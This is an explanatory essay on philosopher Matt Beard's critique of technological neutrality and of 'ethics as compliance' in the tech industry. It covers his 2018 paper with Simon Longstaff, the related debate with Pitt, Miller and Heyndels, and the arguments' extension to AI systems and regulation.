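# Matt Beard on technological neutrality and "ethics as compliance" in the technology industry

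## Who is Matt Beard, and where does he make this argument?

Matt Beard is an Australian moral philosopher who writes about technology, war and leadership. From 2018 to 2021, for most of that time as a Fellow of The Ethics Centre in Sydney, he argued that every technology has values built into its design, and that its designers are responsible for them. He also argued that technology companies are wrong to treat ethics as a set of rules to satisfy or a reputation to protect, and that engineers should reason about right and wrong as part of their job. He and Simon Longstaff, the Centre's executive director, make this argument most fully in *Ethical by Design*, a paper of more than 120 pages that the Centre published in September 2018.

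### From military ethics to technology

Beard worked on the ethics of war before turning to technology. His doctoral thesis at the University of Notre Dame Australia reappraised just war theory, which concerns when a state may go to war and how it may fight, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's short biography, *Matthew Beard*. He went on to write about torture, cyberwar, the enhancement of soldiers and the psychological injuries of veterans. He also advised the Australian Army on military ethics, including technology design, according to The Ethics Centre's web page for *Ethical by Design* (2018). *Ethical by Design* reflects this background, using guns, the Gatling gun and autonomous weapons as examples in its argument.

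His profile on The Conversation, a news site for academic writers, lists an associate lectureship at Notre Dame alongside the Fellowship at The Ethics Centre, where he researched ethical principles for technology. He also led major consulting projects there and designed products and services, according to *Dr Matt Beard*, a speaker biography from IPAA ACT, a professional body for public servants. He is the resident philosopher on *Short & Curly*, an ABC podcast that teaches children ethics, and won the Australasian Association of Philosophy's prize for media engagement in 2016. This mix of research, consulting and popular work explains the register of his technology writing, most of which is for designers and newspaper readers. His academic publications are mainly in military ethics.

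By October 2020 Beard had moved to the Cranlana Centre for Ethical Leadership, which runs programs for people in senior posts. He directs its Vincent Fairfax Fellowship, a leadership program that Cranlana offers with Monash University and two philanthropic foundations. He has also worked with the boards of large Australian companies, according to CASE's speaker biography, *Dr. Matt Beard*.

The Ethics Centre is a not-for-profit organisation that Longstaff has led since 1991. It works through consulting, public writing and volunteer-led programs, according to Altiorem's *The Ethics Centre*, an entry in an online library. So it sells ethical advice to the kind of organisation that the 2018 paper urges to take ethics more seriously. As the paper's publisher, the Centre had a commercial interest in the argument being accepted, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Beard (2019), in *MIT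 Media Lab*, himself worried that "the kind of ethics that gets paid gets made". He counted the Centre among the many groups then producing guides and frameworks for AI ethics, and wrote that some of these groups wanted to solve the problems while others wanted something to charge clients for. He did not say which kind the Centre was.

### Some terms

The value-neutrality thesis is the claim that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its use can be judged. On this account, a kitchen knife has no moral character, and any praise or blame for using it goes to the user. Beard and Longstaff take the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" as the thesis's best-known expression. They trace the thesis to technological instrumentalism, the view that technology is a mere tool, and reject both.

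Ethics washing means using talk of ethics to improve a company's image or to keep regulators away. A clear example would be a firm that publishes AI principles and appoints an advisory board, then releases its product as already planned.

In "ethics as compliance", by contrast, the company may be entirely sincere. It finds out what the requirements are, meets them, and considers the ethical question settled. The phrase is a summary label for what Beard opposes. The nearest wording in the 2018 paper is in the authors' explanation of why they give designers principles instead of detailed rules. They argue that rules would weaken the designers' own sense of responsibility and risk "a culture of compliance rather than a culture of genuine responsibility".

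### The texts, in order

- August 2018. Beard (2018), in *When you hire a philosopher as your ethicist*, profiled Petrina Coventry, a philosopher who had spent much of her career in corporate human resources. The article contains the line "Compliance is cure, ethics is prevention". The words are Coventry's, and Beard reports them without comment, so they are poor evidence of his own view.
- September 2018. *Ethical by Design*, with Longstaff. The authors meant designers to use it at work, and they asked for criticism and gave an email address for it.
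- October 2018. Beard joined Fiona Kerr, Seth Stephens-Davidowitz and Mark Pesce on a panel with the title "Recalibrating big tech's moral compass". The recording dates from 24 October, according to Integrity 20's *Matt Beard*, the event's speaker page.
- May 2019. The Ethics Centre posted a talk that Beard gave in Las Vegas at the conference of Atlassian, an Australian software company. The notice for the talk, Beard (2019), in *How to build good technology*, promises seven principles where the paper has eight, presumably because the paper sets the one numbered 0 apart as a "governing principle".
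- July 2019. An essay on FaceApp, a phone app that used AI to make faces look older. Beard admitted to being pulled in two directions about who was responsible for the careless sharing of photographs. Designers strip out the pauses in which a user might think, but users want them gone.
- September 2019. The essay on the MIT Media Lab, which asks who pays for technology and who gains standing from it.
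- December 2019. Beard (2019), in *To fix the problem of deepfakes we must treat the cause*, wrote for *The Guardian* about realistic fake media and about leaving the technology sector to manage its own mess. Mishra, in *Tech Designers Fail To Understand The Human Effects Sometimes*, also interviewed him on deepfakes, for the Indian magazine *Outlook*.
- October 2020. A podcast interview, Philanthropy Australia's *The new ethical tests for our leaders*, introduced Beard as the new director of the Vincent Fairfax Fellowship. Its announced subject was leadership during COVID-19.
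- February 2021. Beard's essay on Facebook's news ban (2021) followed the company's removal of news from its Australian service during a dispute over paying publishers. He argued that Facebook had cultivated the publishers' dependence on it and so owed them something. He blamed the publishers too: they had taken on a platform and, with it, the platform's values.

Later sources add little to Beard's argument about technology. Beard (2024) wrote an article for Cranlana about leaders making "space for ethics", meaning room for people to reflect, talk openly and change their minds. It mentions generative AI once, in a list of recent technological shifts. IPAA ACT credits him with contributing to national AI ethics policy but gives no document or date. Cranlana has since published two pieces by his colleagues that sound close to his concerns, one by Stone and Greenwood on the ethics of AI and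 one by Stone, in July 2026, on the limits of tick-box ethics training. Beard's argument about technology is therefore found mainly in texts from 2018 to 2021, which discuss the AI of those years, such as face filters, deepfakes and software that scores offenders. Other people have to extend the argument to the chatbots and AI agents of 2026, as The Ethics Centre did in its own guide for AI that year.

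### Why the 2018 paper is about ordinary products

Beard and Longstaff begin by arguing that ethical reflection is at its best in the fields people usually associate with the ethics of technology, killer robots and nuclear power. The Manhattan Project scientists, who built the first atomic bombs, knew they faced a moral choice, though scholars still disagree about whether they chose rightly. Beard and Longstaff see greater danger where the stakes are not obvious and the harms are hard to foresee, because a design process may then not consider ethics at all. Their main aim is to guide design in those cases.

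The paper later gives the example of Australian researchers who, in 2001, tried to control mice by making them infertile, using the mousepox virus to carry a contraceptive vaccine. The gene they added also disabled the animals' defences against the virus. An infection that normally causes minor symptoms killed every mouse in the laboratory tests within nine days, and it resisted vaccination. Mousepox is closely related to smallpox, so the project had produced knowledge that someone might use to make a terrible weapon.

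The contrast is less secure than it looks. The authors cite nothing for the claim that reflection is best in the headline fields, and the Manhattan Project is an awkward model for them because its scientists saw the moral problem clearly and the bombs were built and dropped anyway. At most, the example shows that people must notice a problem before they can deal with it. The paper also does not keep strictly to unobvious cases, since one of its case studies is killer robots.

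### How the paper is built

In the opening chapters, Beard and Longstaff introduce designers to six ethical theories, including consequentialism (judging acts by their outcomes) and deontology (judging them by duties). They look for a "reflective equilibrium" rather than choosing one theory. Someone reaches this equilibrium by adjusting principles and particular verdicts until they fit together, and Beard and Longstaff hope the resulting set of judgements will suit people who start from any of the six. They then describe technology both as the things people make and as a habit of seeing the world as something to measure, control and use. They call this habit "techno-logic".

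The authors then present four "techno-ethical myths", beliefs that make ethics look pointless or impossible in design work. They want readers to be able to answer colleagues who voice these beliefs.

"Technology is value-neutral" is the myth that they consider most harmful, and their case against it turns on how design shapes what people do.

They argue that saying "We should blame the artefacts if things go wrong" confuses causal responsibility with moral responsibility. A machine can cause harm, but only a person can be morally responsible for it, because moral responsibility requires an agent who could have acted otherwise. They add that companies divide work among small teams, each team sees only its own piece, and everybody assumes that ethics is somebody else's job.

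Beard and Longstaff answer two versions of the claim that "we can't halt the tide of technology". The first is that innovation is unstoppable, and they reply that every step is a human choice. The second is the designer's excuse that somebody will build the thing anyway, so the designer may as well do it. They reply that our loved ones will certainly die some day, but this does not entitle us to kill them for pay. This reply shows that inevitability does not justify profiting from a harm. It is much weaker against a developer who says that a careful firm should get there before a careless one, because this developer claims to be making the outcome better. Beard and Longstaff also cite experiments in which people with more belief in free will cheated less, and they worry that fatalism about technology might likewise weaken people's sense of responsibility. The experiments concerned free will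 in general, so applying them to technology is conjecture.

The myth that "we can hold off on the ethical questions" has a respected defender in the psychologist Steven Pinker, who in 2015 told bioethicists to "get out of the way" of research that could save lives. Beard and Longstaff grant that delay has a moral downside, but reply that creating a technology removes one of the strongest protections against its misuse, which is that it doesn't exist. Designers are therefore in what they call a double bind, because they risk either releasing something bad or holding back something good. Beard and Longstaff conclude that a team should work out how to balance these risks before it has to decide.

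The framework that follows has three parts. Purpose is the reason for doing something, values are the goods to pursue, and principles distinguish right from wrong ways of pursuing them. Beard and Longstaff decline to tell designers which values to serve, since medical and military technology will reasonably serve different ones, but they intend the principles to apply to everything from algorithms to wheelbarrows.

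| No. | Principle | In a few words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ought before can | Being able to build something does not show that anyone should |
| 1 | Non-instrumentalism | Do not make people mere parts of the machine |
| 2 | Self-determination | Maximise the freedom of everyone affected |
| 3 | Responsibility | Anticipate all possible uses and design for them |
| 4 | Net benefit | Do as much good and as little harm as possible |
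| 5 | Fairness | Treat like cases alike and different cases differently |
| 6 | Accessibility | Include the most vulnerable user |
| 7 | Purpose | Be honest and clear about what the product is for, and make it work |

For each principle after the governing one, the paper gives rules of thumb, questions for a design team and some possible solutions, usually with a case study. The case study for self-determination, for example, is Pokémon Go, a phone game that placed creatures and meeting points at real locations, some on private property. Owners who objected had to go through a laborious process to opt out. The authors suggest that the makers could have asked property owners first.

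A product must satisfy every principle, no amount of benefit makes up for failing one, and a single bad feature makes the whole product ethically unsatisfactory. That standard could be hard to apply, judging by Beard and Longstaff's own fairness example, COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. By the paper's figures, it was right about 60 percent of the time regardless of race, but its mistakes tended to overstate the risk from black offenders and understate the risk from white ones. Equal accuracy and equal treatment in error can both reasonably be called fair, but Beard and Longstaff report that the program could not mathematically deliver both. They ask whether a less unfair system would be an acceptable improvement on human judges, and leave the designer to decide.

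## Why does Beard say that technology is not neutral?

Beard and Longstaff argue against the value-neutrality thesis in about a page, without separating claims that need different kinds of support. These claims concern what a gun does to the person holding it, what its maker must have believed, and how a whole culture thinks. A reader can accept any one of them and reject the others.

### The gun, the car and the app

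Beard and Longstaff start with how a technology changes its user. They write that someone who picks up a gun engages with the world as "a series of potential targets", gains the power to fire lethal shots, and must now choose whether to shoot. They call the question of who did the killing a red herring, because what matters is how much easier the gun made murder.

Part of this claim is psychological, and the evidence for that part is mixed. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller also rejects neutrality, but he recalls that the M-16 rifle he carried through about three years of non-combat military service felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero, and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger. The other part is that a gun makes killing quick and easy, which was true of both Miller's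 rifle and Canada's gun, regardless of how either man felt. But calling the killer a red herring goes too far, and is hard to reconcile with the paper's own claim that only people can be morally responsible.

Beard and Longstaff also argue that whoever makes a gun implies that killing is sometimes acceptable, just as making the car implied that freedom of movement is good and making the printing press implied that spreading information is good. The Ethics Centre's *With great power comes great responsibility* (2018), an article that presented Beard's case two months after the paper, grants that the claim about killing may well be true. The danger, on this account, is that people often don't notice such claims.

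This inference is shaky. A printer may have just wanted to sell Bibles, and a gunsmith may make hunting rifles, or pistols he hopes nobody will fire. Even if the maker did hold the belief, that is a fact about the maker, and something else has to connect the belief to the finished object.

Beard and Longstaff's broadest claim is about a habit of mind they call techno-logic, an idea they take from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and the French thinker Jacques Ellul. They argue that the habit produces artefacts, which reinforce it, and soon every problem looks like a missing or badly designed product. They mention the start-up formula "Uber, but for X" and the Gatling gun, which its inventor meant to reduce casualties.

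Beard and Longstaff's fullest example is an experiment, published in 2014, in which researchers used Facebook's algorithm to change the mix of positive and negative posts in people's news feeds and found that this could influence their moods. They object that the researchers neither screened people for mental health problems nor debriefed them afterwards. They also ask what kind of thinking allowed the experiment, and whether Facebook's idea of excellence went any further than efficiency, control and measurement.

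Northern Public Radio's *Technology of the gun* (2022) notes that Heidegger did not dispute the definition of technology as an instrument. So a person can hold that technology is a tool and still worry about techno-logic. Beard and Longstaff partly do this, since they define artefacts as instruments of human will before they reject instrumentalism.

In July 2019 Beard applied the idea to users. In *Should you be afraid of apps like FaceApp?*, Beard (2019) wrote that millions of people had uploaded their faces to FaceApp before journalists raised questions about the data, and that plenty probably installed the app after reading about the problem. They asked how much fun they would have, not what they were taking part in. He imagined the company selling the photographs to a buyer who used them to train software for tracking down Russian dissidents. One face would make no difference to such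 a dataset, but Beard borrowed an answer from climate ethics, where some philosophers hold that people must not add to a harm even if their own share changes nothing. He thought the scenario very unlikely and expected the company to use the faces mainly to improve its own software.

The essay is good on complicity, but it is weak evidence for techno-logic. Beard himself compares careless sharing to comfort eating, where the pleasure is immediate and the harm distant. That comparison is enough to explain careless sharing, and it applies equally to behavior that has nothing to do with technology.

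Techno-logic is also of limited practical use, because if most artefacts carry the values of efficiency and control, knowing this can't help a designer choose between two versions of a product. The paper turns to affordances for this choice.

### How a design steers its user

An affordance is a feature that invites, eases, hinders or blocks a way of using something. In *Artifacts and affordances*, Tollon (2021) traces the concept to ecological psychology, which studies how people perceive the possibilities for action around them. Beard and Longstaff use a list of six affordances that Jenny Davis and James Chouinard published in 2016.

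| Affordance | What the feature does | Example in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Recommends an action but leaves others open | A doorbell (a visitor can still knock) |
| Demand | Makes an action a condition of use | A cash machine that needs a PIN |
| Encouragement | Promotes one action above others | A chair with lumbar support |
| Discouragement | Makes an action take extra effort | An unsubscribe link in small, hard-to-find text |
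| Refusal | Prevents an action | A password screen |
| Allowance | Favours no action over another | A car that can travel at many speeds |

The verbs are metaphors, since objects such as doorbells don't want anything, but they show differences in force that the word "affords" would hide. An early version of the list appeared on The Society Pages, a sociology site. It grew out of a student's question about a wooden fence and a perimeter rope, which both keep people off a property, though the fence does so much more forcefully.

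The paper leaves out half of Davis's model. Davis told Laddapong (2021), in *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, that one must also ask for whom a thing affords an action, and under what circumstances. This depends on whether people perceive the option, have the skill to take it, and have social and institutional support for doing so. Beard and Longstaff come close to this when they say that a lock refuses entry to most people but only discourages someone who can pick it.

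They fit affordances into a three-stage process. At the proposal stage, designers choose a problem and build features to solve it. At the mediation stage, a user meets those features and considers how to use them. At the purposing stage, the user acts, though not always as the designers hoped. For example, a homeless person may sleep on a bench designed for sitting. Throughout the process, the user has access only to the features, not the intentions behind them. In *The new rules of ethical design in tech*, Beard (2019) compares this to a toddler with a new toy, who chews it, throws it and paints with it. He adds that when a social media company hides its privacy settings, users may infer that they should leave them alone, whatever the company tells them elsewhere.

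Values become part of a technology through its features. Explicit values are goods that the makers openly pursue, such as security in a home alarm. Implicit values come in through the technology's purpose and design, often without anyone noticing. In Beard and Longstaff's example, the maker of an expensive watch openly values accuracy and implicitly values exclusivity.

They then divide responsibility between designers and users. Designers are responsible for the product's intended purpose, its nudges and other affordances, its explicit and implicit values, and how open it is to other uses. Users are responsible for how they respond to the affordances, any new purpose they find, and most effects on their own lives. Both are responsible for market demand, because customers create it and designers agree to meet it. Harm to non-users is mainly the designer's responsibility, though users who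 know about it share the blame. Designers are not to blame for what they could not foresee. If they can foresee a misuse but cannot prevent it, such as an attack with a hammer, they may still go ahead, provided the benefits outweigh the harm, they do not intend the harm, and they have taken all reasonable steps against it.

This division is least clear where companies compete for attention. According to the paper, the maker of a video game is not responsible if a player loses track of time and misses a job interview, unless the maker set out to influence players subconsciously. But the paper's example of a subtle nudge is a streaming service that queues the next video. Whether the viewer or the company is responsible for the time lost depends on what the company intended, and outsiders can rarely find that out.

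### Two features of Pokémon Go

The analysis works best on particular features. In 2016 the crowds that Pokémon Go drew disrupted traffic, businesses and religious services. The game included sites by default, and opting out a key location required proof of ownership, photographs, and the site's latitude and longitude. These requirements discouraged opting out, in Davis and Chouinard's sense, and they applied to people who might never have installed the game. The default favoured a full map over the consent of non-users. An opt-in process would favour consent, but many owners would never reply, and players would have fewer places to go.

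Players also hatched virtual eggs by walking. But the game counted their steps only while the app was open, which helped to keep them on the app and made it hard to walk quickly or safely. Beard and Longstaff would have let it count steps with the screen locked, which would favour exercise and attention to the street over time in the app.

Both comparisons are persuasive because each sets a real feature beside a specific alternative. A designer doesn't need a theory of embedded values to see the trade-offs between the two versions.

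One of the faults Beard lists in the game is a harder case. A poison-gas Pokémon appeared at the Holocaust Museum in Washington. The game's algorithm placed creatures at random in many locations, so quite possibly nobody chose to put this one there, and it is hard to name a value that the placement expressed. More plausibly, the designers had not given the game a way to distinguish a memorial from a shopping centre, and they could have foreseen the need for one.

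### Does influence on behaviour amount to a value?

Influencing behaviour isn't enough to show that an object contains values. A mountain range discourages travel, but nobody would say it values isolation. The obvious difference between the mountain range and a park bench with a bar across the middle is that somebody put the bar there for a reason.

The paper is unclear about the role of designers' intentions. It describes purpose as independent of them, yet calls affordances "a manifestation of the designers' intentions". The two statements are compatible if designers decide the features and users decide the purpose. But in 2019 Beard wrote that affordances are present "whether you intend them to be or not". That version is better because it allows for implicit values, but it loses the simple contrast between technology and the mountain.

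Beard and Longstaff also call allowances neutral with regard to action, and so concede that some features are neutral. Their example is poor, because a carmaker that could fit a speed limiter and does not has made a choice between speed and safety.

Tollon objects to any account that ties an artefact's values to its designers' intentions. Those intentions are hard to discover, and because they belong to the moment of design, such an account implies that the artefact's values could never change afterwards. He prefers to start from affordances, and to grade them by their force and by whether they are meaningful.

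The American philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the fullest defence of neutrality in 2014. He can accept everything said so far about doorbells and opt-outs, because it all concerns why people made things and what they do with them. He denies only that the things themselves contain values. As Miller reconstructs the argument, an artefact contains a value non-trivially only if people can identify that value empirically from the artefact, and they cannot.

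Pitt's test case is a set of low bridges over the Long Island parkways. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses, and with them black people who relied on public transport. Historians dispute the story, but philosophers still use it as an example. Pitt asks where the value is on the blueprint. The drawing gives the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, and he sees no principled reason to call one number a value and not the other. He also asks whose values a football stadium would contain, since the university president, the players and the students all see different things in it. For Pitt, a value is somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs, and it motivates action. He agrees that engineers bring values to their decisions, but thinks this is true of everyone who makes decisions.

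He also worries that saying machines have values lets people blame the machine. Beard and Longstaff share this worry. Miller answers that claims of neutrality also let people avoid blame, as when arms dealers say that they only supply neutral tools.

Miller replies that people can find values by asking what a feature is for. City benches with dividers look ordinary until someone asks what the dividers are for and realises they stop homeless people from lying down. He proposes that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. This test would not establish that Pokémon Go embodied a preference for screen time if the makers had another justification for requiring players to keep the app open, such as avoiding the battery drain of tracking in the background.

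Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that artefacts last. Moses's bridges remained after American attitudes to race had changed greatly. Engineers could have made the New York subway accessible to disabled people at the start, but doing it now would mean digging up much of the system. This is an excellent practical reason to think about values early, but it is a weaker answer to Pitt, who can admit that a racist decision had lasting effects without agreeing that the bridges themselves are racist.

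Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, also rejects Pitt's conclusion but disagrees with Miller about what is wrong with it. Heyndels argues that hidden values are no problem for Pitt, because people may overlook a value that they could identify if they looked. In Heyndels's view, Pitt's mistake is to treat a bridge as a mere physical object. Physics can describe a hammer's mass and shape but can't determine whether it is a bad hammer, because that depends on what hammers are for. A proper description of an artefact therefore has to include its function. Historians regularly discover functions from documents, and sociologists do so by studying what an object does for a group. Once they establish that a sea dike is there to protect people from floods, they have identified the value of safety in it.

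This is the most convincing reply to Pitt, but it supports less than Beard and Longstaff claim. Heyndels takes neutrality to mean that no artefact can ever embody a moral value, so a single counterexample, the dike, is enough to refute it. Beard and Longstaff argue in their 2018 paper that most technologies, and perhaps all, carry implicit values. A kitchen knife's function is to cut, which is separate from whatever good or harm comes of the cutting. Tollon takes this contrast with the dike from earlier work by Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes. The old slogan may be nearly right for knives. Heyndels also allows that an artefact's values can change if most people come to use it for something morally different, so designers do not permanently settle what those values are.

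Examples such as bridges and benches encourage readers to look for a culprit. In *Technology Is Not Neutral*, a post on The Frailest Thing, L. M. Sacasas argues that critics who blame only malicious design still assume that technology is neutral, and blame designers instead of users for misusing it. Well-meant technologies shape people's characters too. Tollon gives the example of the microwave oven, which made a frozen meal for one quick and easy, and so made eating alone more attractive, though presumably nobody designed it to break up family dinners. Techno-logic covers such cases, and Beard warned in the deepfakes essay that a technical fix would reinforce the logic that caused the problem. The proposed repairs to Pokémon Go, an opt-in map and a better step counter, don't address that logic, because the game would still turn a walk into points.

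### AI systems and values that nobody chose

The argument is harder to make about trained AI systems, because programmers do not write a large model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers until the outputs score well, and some of the resulting behaviour surprises the people who ran the training. The Ethics Centre's *The question AI can’t answer for us* (2026), which introduces the Centre's guide for AI, acknowledges that such systems "don't fit neatly into frameworks built for more legible technologies". It mentions invented legal precedents and hiring recommendations that encode historical bias, but says that the ethical foundations of 2018 have not changed and that only their application is new.

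Parts of the 2018 argument carry over easily to AI. A company still decides what to train a model for, whom to sell it to and what appears on the screen, and the affordances of a chatbot's interface work like those of any other product. AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents about the values and conduct they want from their models. In Beard and Longstaff's terms, these are explicit values. But Miller says that design documents in general only help people identify an artefact's values, and that the values are not located in the documents. Only testing can establish whether a trained model behaves as its developer's document describes.

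Miller's test for embedded values works badly here because it depends on whether a feature has some other reasonable justification, and nobody chose the individual numbers inside a model for a reason. Heyndels's account works better because it covers unintended functions. For example, an HP camera that was the subject of a controversy in 2009 tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's. People can establish this by trying the camera on different faces, without proving a racist intention, and researchers can test a hiring model on different applicants in the same way. Heyndels concludes that such products go against the value of fairness. A follower of Pitt could agree, and call this a judgement on the camera's effects.

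Responsibility changes less than the Centre suggests. A developer can't predict which legal case a chatbot will invent, but can predict that it will sometimes invent one, so developers can rarely excuse the harm as unforeseeable. Beard and Longstaff already require designers to update or recall a product when unexpected harm appears. The harder problem is that they mostly divide responsibility between a designer and a user, while an AI hiring tool may involve one company that trained the model, another that adapted it, an employer that bought it, and an applicant who never agreed to its use.

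Software that sorts job applicants is in one respect a better example for Beard and Longstaff than the gun. Miller defines a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Unlike a bridge, the software produces a ranking. It does little else, and the ranking has some basis even if nobody at the company could state it.

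## What does Beard think is wrong with ethics as compliance or public relations?

A company that sells hiring software could meet every anti-discrimination rule that applies to it without knowing why its software ranks one applicant above another. Beard and Longstaff would say that the company had not yet thought about ethics. Beard makes several such arguments in the 2018 paper and in four essays from 2019 and 2020. They concern different faults, and a firm that sincerely follows rules needs a different remedy from one that talks about ethics to keep regulators away.

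### Principles and rules

Beard and Longstaff give designers principles instead of detailed rules partly because they fear a "culture of compliance", in which designers feel less responsible for their own decisions. Similarly, workers with a safety manual can come to think that their job is only to follow it, and that anything it leaves out is its author's fault.

The other reason Beard and Longstaff leave the means to designers is expertise. Their paper covers everything from household appliances to biotechnology, and an ethicist can't say what an off-switch would look like in synthetic biology. The condition is that designers show publicly how they have applied each principle.

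By a principle they mean a general guide that leaves room for different values. The Golden Rule, for example, requires people to treat others as they would like others to treat them, but doesn't specify what treatment they should want. "The goal of a principle isn't conformity, but consistency," they write. Two game companies could both take self-determination seriously but deal with landowners differently, one by asking permission first and the other by making it very easy for them to remove their land from the map. A rule requiring prior consent would allow only the first approach.

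Beard and Longstaff cite no evidence that rules weaken responsibility, though it is easy to find cases where requiring something makes it worth less. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026) remembers a notice on the back of a railway station's cash register that told staff to smile when they gave change, and he asks what a smile is worth when it is ordered. His point is about treating people as instruments, but the example also shows that compliance can't make people sincere. However, much of what people want from technology is like the correct change, which is worth the same whatever the motive. For example, encrypting a password database protects its users regardless of why the engineer did it.

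Rules can also help a designer who wants to do the right thing. An engineer who objects to a launch is in a stronger position with a rule than with a principle that the manager can interpret differently. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, reports that ethics boards and principles in technology companies lack the authority to stop projects, and that engineers who protest often resign or lose their jobs. Beard and Longstaff don't rely only on principles either. One of their "rules of thumb" is a rule in the ordinary sense, since it calls for an indestructible record of everyone who has designed, made, serviced or owned a device.

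Principles may have the same weakness as rules. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, quotes a warning that an ethics code can grow into a system that gets more attention than the commitments behind it and leaves people with "routinized obedience". He also mentions a controlled study in which ethical guidelines did not change software engineers' behaviour, but leaves open whether that result applies elsewhere.

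Van Maanen prefers to start from cases. He recalls a 1970s American commission on research with human subjects, whose members usually agreed about what to do in a particular case but began to disagree when they discussed their moral reasons. Judging by this example, the case studies are the most useful parts of the 2018 paper.

### Ethics for profit, and trust

In his September 2019 essay on ethical design, Beard tells companies not to take up ethics as a way to make money or attract good recruits. A company with that motive will drop ethics as soon as something else serves the purpose better. He suggests asking a company that claims to take ethics seriously how much restraint and accountability it would accept, and whether it would sack its best performer for bad conduct.

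The argument matters only where doing right conflicts with making money, and some people in the industry say it doesn't. Green quotes a LinkedIn engineer who argued that a biased product eventually limits the growth of its own user base, so fairness is good business. But a senior researcher at another technology company said that if staff see an ethics process as a roadblock that adds no value, they "literally will not do it".

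Google's record is closer to what Beard predicts. It withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after employees objected, and then published AI guidelines. By 2021, Green writes, it was aggressively seeking new defence contracts. The withdrawal didn't end Google's pursuit of defence work, but we can't infer Google's motive from that, since a company that adopted its principles sincerely might also give way under pressure.

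In *Big tech's Trojan Horse to win your trust*, Beard (2020) distinguishes the trust that companies win through convenience from the trust they deserve. Convenience produces what he calls implied trust, in which people act as though they trust a service, whatever they believe about it. In a 2018 survey, 66 percent of Facebook users had little or no trust in how the platform used their data, yet they kept handing it over. Genuine trust is a considered belief that a company's interests match one's own and that it wants to take care of its users. People need time to form such a belief, so Beard advises companies to add some friction to their products, which they usually try to make seamless.

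His other main example is weaker. In 2016 an Uber driver in Kalamazoo, Michigan, murdered six people during a night of driving, and passengers kept booking rides after hearing that a suspected killer was picking people up through the app. Beard takes this as trust that came from convenience. But passengers might have thought they were unlikely to get that driver.

Beard adds that relying on convenience is "bad for business", because customers who feel tricked are fickle, and he quotes the head of Salesforce, a software company, on the importance of trust. This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2019. A company that adds friction because loyal customers are worth more will remove it when that stops being true. Perhaps Beard meant the business case only to get managers to listen, and hoped they would later act for better reasons, but he doesn't say so. His own examples also count against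 the business case, because the passengers kept riding and the Facebook users stayed. If convenience keeps customers who distrust a company, the company will lose little business through their distrust.

### Hindsight and the law

In June 2019, Cole (2019) reported in *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* on DeepNude, a $50 program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. The creator withdrew it the next day. In his deepfakes essay that December, Beard quoted the creator's fear that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high". He called this kind of regret "the conscience of hindsight", because developers discover their moral doubts only after journalists expose a product and the public objects.

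Beard says the creator cancelled the launch, but the app was already out when Cole wrote about it, and within days a small group of people was trying to revive it. This correction strengthens his argument, since by then the creator's regret could not undo the release. The word "misuse" applies the value-neutrality thesis to a product that fits it very badly, because undressing women was the program's function and Beard could not think of a legitimate use for it.

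In an interview with Mishra, Beard said that people who made fake pornography of celebrities at home had not considered the women and "were just doing it because they could". He thought that keen innovators easily come to see ethics as one more hurdle. He also pointed out that open-source software had made deepfakes possible, and asked when developers should make a technology open to everyone. That question is harder than the one about DeepNude, because general software has many uses and its developers can't know most of them.

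Platforms then have to deal with what developers release, and do so inconsistently. When a doctored video made the American politician Nancy Pelosi appear drunk, YouTube removed it, Facebook ranked it lower in its news feed, and Twitter left it up. Beard wants legal standards and "significant regulation" as well as ethics, though he thinks even these would leave techno-logic in place.

Beard therefore doesn't offer ethics as a substitute for law. In the design essay he observed that much of the talk about technology ethics was hostile to regulation, because companies hoped that being ethical would allow them to regulate themselves, and he rejected that use of ethics. Ethics can guide judgement and explain why something is wrong, but in his view the weakest party also needs recourse to justice, which law and regulation help to provide. A developer's conscience does little for a woman whose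 face appears in a DeepNude picture unless somebody can make the developer stop. The 2018 paper is more tentative and leaves legislators to decide which of its principles should be obligatory.

A ban on AI "nudification" apps, the kind of product Beard condemned, began to apply across the European Union on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies only have to comply with this rule, and nothing is lost by that, because a product with no decent use leaves no design judgement worth protecting. Beard and Longstaff's warning about rules makes more sense for products with a good purpose that designers can pursue well or badly.

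But legislators also acted with hindsight. The ban came more than seven years after DeepNude, and the amendment that introduced it also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until those duties apply, someone still has to decide what the systems should do. This is a better argument for ethical judgement inside companies than anything Beard says about business.

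### Who pays for the ethics

Beard's essay on the MIT Media Lab is about the people who produce ethical advice. Joi Ito, the lab's director, had resigned after reports about funding linked to Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender whom MIT had listed as a disqualified donor. Beard argues that funders influence where the most talented researchers go and what problems they work on, and so gain power over the norms that will later govern technology. A company can gain this power without bribing anyone, simply by funding the ethicists whose questions it likes.

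Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in the lab's AI ethics group, gave a harsher account in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). As Green summarises it, Ochigame described talk of "ethical AI" as part of a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Ochigame also said that the Partnership on AI, a coalition founded by large technology companies, had reduced political questions about criminal justice to technical ones. Some readers replied that this account ignored the many scholars and activists who use ethics to expose harm. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, describes a "virtue economy" in which technology companies are the buyers and university ethics labs the suppliers.

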